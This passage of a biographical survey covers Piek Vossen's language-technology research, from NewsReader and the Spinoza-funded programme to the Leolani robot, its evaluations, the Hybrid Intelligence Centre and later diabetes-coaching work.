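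Ideally, a translated article would produce the same graph as the original. The Spanish programs reproduced about 3% of the English triples, and the Italian and Dutch programs less than 1%. Scores for names were much higher, at 35–40%, because a triple matches only if the event, the participant and the relation between them all match.

### The Spinoza Prize

Vossen received the Spinoza Prize from the Netherlands Organisation for Scientific Research (NWO) during NewsReader's first year. NWO-I's *Professor of Theoretical Physics Mikhail Katsnelson receives Spinoza Prize 2013* (2013) describes it as the country's highest scientific award. The other winners that year were Katsnelson and the chemist Bert Weckhuysen. Each winner received €2.5 million for research of their choice, according to ChemistryViews.

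According to the Dutch trade publication Computable, Vossen won the Spinoza Prize mainly for the linked wordnets of EuroWordNet, as a basis for comparing meaning and culture across languages, and for his later work on connecting wordnets to ontologies. The article also mentioned a spoken dialogue system that his team had built to answer telephone questions for municipalities, and the "History Recorder", which became the aim of NewsReader.

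The prize paid for a research programme called Understanding Language by Machines. Vossen (2013) advertised its first jobs in *PhD and PostDoc positions (computational) linguists at VU University Amsterdam*, where he objected that existing methods treated language as "a closed-world of relations between words". Words are highly ambiguous and vague, but people do not notice this in conversation because the social situation makes the meaning clear. The programme aimed to measure this ambiguity and to build models of the situation that would help a computer resolve it.

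The objection recalls Vossen's dictionary research, in which the definition of *round* led to *circular*, whose definition led back to *round*. A program can still infer a great deal from relations between words, for instance that a sale involves a buyer and a seller. But to identify which sale a headline refers to, it also needs information about particular companies and dates, which NewsReader took from DBpedia and from the articles. Since DBpedia is drawn from Wikipedia, NewsReader connected words to records of the world but not to anything a computer could perceive.

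Sources differ on whether the programme had four or five subprojects. The 2013 advertisement announced four, to start in 2014, while VU Amsterdam's profile of Vossen counts five. The fifth is a robot project from 2020 to 2024, which VU Amsterdam's *Make Robots Talk and Think* labels "ULM-project 5". The programme therefore started with four and later gained a fifth. The original four asked these questions:

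| Subproject | Question |
|---|---|
| The borders of ambiguity | How much ambiguity can a program resolve using only relations between words and very large amounts of text? |
| Word, concept, perception and brain | How do words relate to perception and to patterns of brain activity? |
| Stories and world views | How do people use stories and their views of the world to interpret changes around them? |
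| A quantum model of text understanding | Can a program postpone its decisions about words and grammar until it has considered the wider context? |

The first subproject built on DutchSemCor and the third on NewsReader. GRaSP, a main result of the work on stories and world views, lets researchers compare what different sources believe about the same events. The lab also published EventStoryLine, a set of annotated texts and scoring programs for testing how well software extracts storylines.

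The "quantum" subproject addressed a weakness of systems that work in fixed steps, where an early mistake affects everything that follows. Based on NewsReader's results, Vossen and colleagues similarly recommended that future systems keep several possible analyses and choose the most coherent one at the end, instead of accepting the highest-scoring answer at each step.

### What a large news collection can show

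VU Amsterdam's *Language technology sheds new light on social debates* describes the wider goal as a "perspective web", which would combine many sources so that no single one dominates. Vossen's team collected material on vaccination and its side effects for this purpose. With enough articles, researchers can see who makes a claim, when others start to repeat or deny it, and how certain they sound. A large collection also fills gaps in reference works. NewsReader had 44,202 triples about Porsche, compared with 155 in DBpedia, although many of NewsReader's triples were probably wrong, given the error rate in the sample that raters checked.

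Repetition does not make a claim more reliable, because newspapers often print the same agency report and a hundred articles may depend on one witness. News collections also lack events that no journalist reported, and the car-industry collection left out very short and very long articles.

The billion triples are not evidence of understanding either. NewsReader could correctly identify a seller because it had learned from labelled sentences where the seller usually appears in a sentence. Its inferences about ownership came from rules that people had written. The translation test is more informative, because someone who understood an article would give much the same account of it in either language.

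### The lab's methods after language models

The lab has since tried other ways of studying how sources describe events. In its Dutch FrameNet project (2019–2023), researchers set out to collect many texts about similar situations and compare their wording. When researchers know in advance which situation the texts describe, they avoid the merging problem that caused NewsReader so much trouble.

Language models changed the lab's methods more fundamentally. NewsReader needed wordnets, lists of roles and hand-written rules, whereas a language model learns patterns from large amounts of text. VU Amsterdam's *Computational lexicology* now describes the lab's staff as specialists in large language models and mentions several medical models they built from Dutch patient records. In 2025, Verkijk and Vossen presented one of these, MedRoBERTa.nl, as the first medical language model pre-trained on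 Dutch electronic health records.

A model of this type learns by predicting hidden words in a text, so nobody has to list the senses of medical terms or arrange them in a hierarchy first. The developers have to protect patients' privacy, and Verkijk and Vossen's work therefore included anonymising the model. The method relies entirely on relations between words, a limitation Vossen had criticised in 2013.

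The lab's research on toxic language still uses explicit ideas about meaning. In *A Position Paper on Toxic Reasoning* (2026), Schouten, Markov and Vossen proposed defining types of toxic language by what a statement implies and what attitude it expresses. This matters because a sentence can demean people without containing an offensive word. NewsReader's ontology and GRaSP were also meant to capture implications and attitudes. *Grounding Toxicity in Real-World Events across Languages*, another of the lab's papers, connects toxic language to the events people are discussing. CLTL has published the code for it.

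## Communicative robots and the Hybrid Intelligence Centre

NewsReader could use only articles and databases to work out what words referred to. A robot is in the same room as the person talking to it, so it can use its camera to work out which mug or person the speaker means. This gave Vossen a new approach to a problem from his dictionary research, where following the definition of *blue* led only to other words.

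In a 2018 interview with Computable, Vossen named identity, reference and perspective as the themes of the robot research. In his example, the software mistakes someone's coffee mug for a mobile phone, and the owner corrects it. When they next meet, the robot should recognise the owner and have a record of what the object is and who owns it.

Vossen coordinated two projects on such robots. The first ran from 2017 to 2019, according to CLTL's *Make Robots Talk*. The successor project, "Make Robots Talk and Think", ran from 2020 to 2024 with money from the Spinoza Prize.

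### How Leolani works

The projects' robot was Leolani, a Pepper humanoid with software from Vossen's lab. Vossen, Baez and colleagues (2018), in *Leolani*, explained that the name is Hawaiian for "voice of an angel". In one of their sample dialogues, a woman called Lenka tells the robot that her friend Bram likes romantic films. The software processes her remark as follows:

1. **Perception.** Face recognition identifies Lenka. Object recognition also runs continuously, but the software stores an object only if someone talks about it.
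2. **Speech.** A Google service converts the sound to text, and the software attributes the sentence to Lenka.
3. **Extraction.** Hand-written rules classify the sentence as a statement and find its subject, verb and object. The software also looks for negation, certainty and emotion.
4. **Storage.** The claim that Bram likes romantic films goes into a knowledge graph with its provenance, including the speaker and the date. If Lenka had asked a question, the software would have searched the graph instead.
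5. **Checking.** The software searches the graph for gaps, uncertainty and conflicts. For example, it may have no record of where someone comes from.
6. **Reply.** It chooses its next action according to goals that the developers set, such as getting to know people or resolving a conflict. Other rules then turn the relevant facts into an English sentence.

Lenka leaves and Bram arrives. He tells the robot that he likes science fiction films. The software now finds two answers to a question for which it expected one, so the robot says it is surprised and repeats both claims, naming Lenka and Bram as their sources.

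The record of who said what is correct, but Bram could easily like both kinds of film. The conflict comes from assuming there is only one answer, which would make more sense for someone's place of birth.

The graph can also store several views of one claim, using the GRaSP model from the news research. Suppose Lenka says, with some surprise, that Bram is laughing. Selene denies it, and Lenka then agrees with Selene. The graph now contains one claim with three views, two of them Lenka's, which show that she changed her mind.

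The software handles its own mistakes differently. In another dialogue, it labels an animal a cat, and Bram says it is a rabbit. The software replaces the label, so when Selene later asks whether the robot has ever seen a cat, the robot says no. Bram's label also overrides any later identification of the same animal as a cat, even one with a higher score. This is useful if Bram is right, but the robot can no longer report that it first identified the animal as a cat.

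### What "theory of mind" means here

Vossen and colleagues describe these abilities as a theory of mind, which means representing what others know and believe, including where it differs from one's own knowledge. Leolani does this by storing each person's claims separately, along with how certain the person sounded.

People can also infer beliefs that nobody has stated. In a common psychological test, a child watches someone put a toy in a box and leave the room. Another person moves the toy, and the child has to say where the first person will look for it. Leolani's graph would contain that person's belief about where the toy is only if someone had stated it. To infer the belief, Leolani would need additional rules about what people can see and remember. It makes no such inferences in the sample dialogues.

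They do include a question about trust: Bram asks whether the robot believes Lenka's statement that she comes from Serbia, and the robot says it does. The software gives this answer because it found no uncertainty or denial attached to her statement, so it would also accept a lie that nobody had challenged. "Memory for sources" would be a more accurate name for what the 2018 system does. A robot that infers beliefs would need such a memory too, since what people say is evidence of what they think.

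The 2018 paper uses dialogues to demonstrate what the software was designed to do. They do not show how often it succeeds, and Vossen and colleagues left the evaluation for later.

### Conversations with students

*Evaluating Agent Interactions Through Episodic Knowledge Graphs* (Báez Santamaría, Vossen and Baier, 2022) describes how three groups of students introduced themselves to the robot Leolani in two conversations each. An episodic knowledge graph served as the robot's memory of particular encounters. The researchers told the students beforehand which kinds of sentence the software could process. Afterwards, the students rated each of the robot's turns from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good).

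The average overall rating was 2.73, below the scale's midpoint of 3. The robot scored best for being understandable (3.41) and worst for being interesting (2.28). Only two of the eight specific criteria averaged above the midpoint, although the researchers wrote that most ratings were above mid-range.

In one transcript, the software misread a student's statement "I like chatting", and the robot's next question treated "like chatting" as a kind of thing. Later questions included "Has thomas own object?", and the student began to answer in the same style, with "I own object". The list of things stored from the conversations includes "object" and "experience-touch", which are useless as information about the student, but also "sushi" and "cats", which the student had mentioned liking.

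The study mainly tested whether graph measurements could replace human ratings. The researchers first explored 62 measures, such as the average number of links per item, and selected 24. The best correlation with the overall rating was 0.194, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. USR, an existing automatic measure of how well a reply fits the conversation, reached 0.088.

Báez Santamaría and colleagues concluded that their method agreed better with human judgement. Both correlations are very weak, however, and when many measures are compared on only six conversations, one can easily come out best by chance. The graph was more useful for diagnosing problems. When the researchers connected Leolani to the chatbot Blenderbot, they could see from the rising number of mentions per claim that Blenderbot kept repeating that it had a dog. The software extracted only six claims from 298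 turns.

### Extracting facts from dialogue

Everything in the robot's memory depends on extracting claims correctly. Vossen, Báez Santamaría and colleagues tested this step separately in *Extracting triples from dialogues for conversational social agents* (2024), published in conference proceedings in 2025. They wrote 331 short statements and questions and compared six programs. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on a set of 88 statements. A complete fact has the right subject, relation and object.

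| Program | Complete facts | Separate parts |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written grammar | 51.1 | 67.1 |
| Multilingual BERT, trained on dialogues | 45.5 | 69.3 |
| ALBERT, trained on dialogues | 27.3 | 47.7 |
| Llama 3.2, given a few examples | 12.5 | 34.5 |
| spaCy, with simple sentence patterns | 11.4 | 34.9 |
| Stanford OpenIE | 0.0 | 27.7 |

The researchers had adjusted the grammar to fit these test sentences, so they regarded its score as an upper limit. They had not tried to improve their instructions to Llama, a general language model. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of what language models could do even then, and current models are much stronger.

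The programs had the most trouble with the relation. None got a complete fact right in the sets on activities and on family and friends.

Real conversation is harder because a fact may be spread over several turns. In one dialogue, someone asks "Do you want to live in New York city?" and the other person answers that the city is too busy and loud. The answer doesn't include the word "no", and a program needs words from the question to work out what the person is rejecting.

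For this task the researchers used 179 dialogues of three turns each. Multilingual BERT, the better of the two models they had trained on such dialogues, extracted complete facts with a precision of 3.29%. It found the right subject 68% of the time, but the right relation only 18%. In a pilot, the complete facts extracted by different human annotators matched with an F-measure of 77%, so people could do the task fairly consistently.

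These dialogues were written chats between people. Vossen and colleagues expected better results for conversations with a robot, because people adapt to it, but worse results for speech. They did not test Llama on the dialogues.

### The Hybrid Intelligence Centre

The Hybrid Intelligence Centre helped to fund this study. Hybrid intelligence combines human and machine intelligence, with machines meant to assist people and not replace them. The University of Groningen (2019) announced on 30 August that the Dutch government's Gravitation programme, which supports long-term research by groups of leading scientists, had awarded the centre €19.0 million. Other accounts, including Amsterdam Data Science's *Hybrid Intelligence Centre Launched*, round this to €20 million.

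The project started in December 2019 and runs for ten years. The six participating universities are VU Amsterdam, the University of Amsterdam, TU Delft, Groningen, Leiden and Utrecht. Twente joined as an associate partner in 2021, according to the University of Twente's *Hybrid Intelligence*. TU Delft's *Kick off hybrid intelligence project* lists four lines of research, on systems that collaborate with people, adapt to change, act responsibly and explain themselves. The planned applications are in healthcare, education and science.

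Vossen was one of five co-applicants for the grant. The main applicant was Frank van Harmelen, a computer scientist at the VU, who leads the centre. VU Amsterdam's *Gravitation Grant recipient Frank van Harmelen* calls Vossen "one of the main co-applicants", and Vossen's university profile calls him a principal investigator. Both descriptions are accurate, but "co-founder" is true only in the loose sense that he helped obtain the grant.

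One of his projects at the centre deals with people and programs that remember the same event differently. In *Human-Agent Co-Construction of Episodic Memories*, Kniele, Donatelli and colleagues (2025) used five wordless comics in place of real events. For each comic, a person's description served as the human memory and one by Google's Gemini model as the program's. Gemini then sorted the information into what both descriptions contained, what only one contained, and what conflicted. The researchers repeated this with a different panel missing from each side's version, as if each observer had briefly looked away.

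Four annotators, working in pairs, marked Gemini's mistakes in the ten resulting summaries. Their agreement was 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, and rose to 0.38 after one annotator looked at a partner's marks and accepted some. With so little agreement, the pilot can identify kinds of error but cannot give a reliable error rate.

The most common problem was deciding which category a detail belonged to. In one description of a comic, two spies walk to a table "shoulder to shoulder", while in the other they wrestle on the way. Gemini classified these details as compatible, but both annotators saw a conflict. Leolani had made the opposite mistake with Bram's taste in films. Kniele and colleagues suggested that a program could ask the person in such cases, but their pilot did not include a conversation.

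Vossen's group also works on health. *A Conversational Agent for Structured Diary Construction*, by Vossen, Báez Santamaría and Baier, describes a program that builds a diary of someone's life through conversation, to give medical researchers context about the person's well-being. Leolani's software became part of Alice 2.0, a care robot that VU Amsterdam says is being tested in care centres.

A newer application is lifestyle coaching for people with diabetes. In a June talk, *Coaching Diabetes Patients by Conversational AI through Event-centric Knowledge Graphs*, Vossen (2026) presented a version of Leolani's platform that uses language models. GPT-4 wrote the test conversations from profiles of imaginary patients. Language models identified what the patients did and how they felt, and rules then placed these events on a timeline.

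The timeline was difficult because people seldom say exactly when something happened. Of 2,376 time expressions, only 19 referred to a point in time, such as "now", while 1,019 were vague, such as "sometimes". Vossen stored each habit as a series of events, so a patient who walks in the park "most days" gets one entry instead of an invented list of walks.

An example from the talk shows that extraction across turns is still a problem. The coach asked a patient called Ali whether he had been tracking his food intake, and GPT-3.5 recorded this as something Ali was doing before he had answered. He then said yes, but if he had said no, his timeline would have contained a false entry. Vossen listed recognising separate events as an unsolved problem, along with recording how much people eat or exercise.

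### Explicit memory and language models

A language model can hold a fluent conversation without a separate knowledge graph. In *A modular architecture for creating multimodal embodied agents*, Baier, Báez Santamaría and Vossen (2025) treat the choice to keep one as a matter of balancing flexibility and control. Their platform records the signals from a conversation and gathers the interpretations in a knowledge graph. Researchers can analyse the recordings to compare whole agents or individual components.

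Developers can inspect a graph's contents, delete a claim or add a rule against repeating it. The facts a language model learns in training are spread over millions or billions of numbers, so a particular fact is hard to find or remove.

A graph also makes it easier to explain an answer. Leolani could name Lenka as the source of the claim about romantic films, whereas a language model on its own has no such record and may invent a source. But if the software misunderstood what someone said, it will attribute the wrong claim to that person, and this error may look more convincing than an answer without a source.

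The two approaches also tend to produce different errors. A system like Leolani often misses or garbles what people say, and its replies can be clumsy. A language model usually replies fluently but may contradict itself or state something false. *The Role of Personal Perspectives in Open-Domain Dialogue* (Báez Santamaría, Krause and colleagues, 2023) blamed such errors in the dialogue systems of the time on a lack of transparency and imprecise memory. None of the tests described above tested Leolani and a language model on the same conversations, so they cannot show which makes fewer mistakes overall.

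Developers no longer have to choose between the two. *Position* (2026) proposes combining a core model with a separate long-term memory that can be updated. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that writes facts and plans to files, each with references to the episodes that support it, while the original records stay unchanged. Leolani similarly links claims to utterances, but its developers defined the form of the facts in advance, whereas this agent writes its own notes.

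### Public statements

Vossen has spoken about conversational machines since around the time of his Spinoza Prize. In VU Amsterdam's *NWO Spinoza Prize winner Piek Vossen*, he predicted that it would be quite a long time before a good psychotherapeutic avatar became a standard Windows app. He added that researchers were making great advances in interpreting facial expressions, tone of voice and context, and that it would eventually be possible to "put all the pieces together".

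Vossen had his own robot by the 2018 interview with Computable, where he emphasised how hard it was to combine the pieces. He said IT specialists often underestimated social interaction, because progress on separate tasks such as speech recognition does not automatically solve the larger problem. Misunderstandings would remain even with perfect technology, so people and robots would have to talk about each other's mistakes.

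He also criticised systems that always choose the most common interpretation. If someone talks about a friend called Ronaldo, he said, a computer interprets the name as the footballer's. Privacy concerned him too, because a robot that tries to learn everything about everyone around it builds up "a kind of robot Facebook".

In a separate, undated interview with Computable about care, Vossen suggested that robots could monitor patients, keep them company and encourage them to exercise. In his view, patients should know from the start that they are dealing with a robot. He also warned that it could become a "gossip robot", and said it should pass on what someone had told it only with that person's permission. He said the robot was not yet ready to solve problems in care and put its level below that of a five-year-old.

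He presented Leolani to the Dutch education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, on 13 July 2022. VU Amsterdam lists his interview with RTL Nieuws on 2 February 2023 about whether the rapid growth of AI threatened jobs, and his invited talk about ChatGPT at the House of Representatives on 15 February 2024.

In the conclusions of his June 2026 talk on diabetes coaching, Vossen calls for natural conversations instead of synthetic ones, and for "Responses by the agent and not by the LLM". In his design, language models help to interpret what a patient says, and the agent reasons over the graph to decide how to respond.
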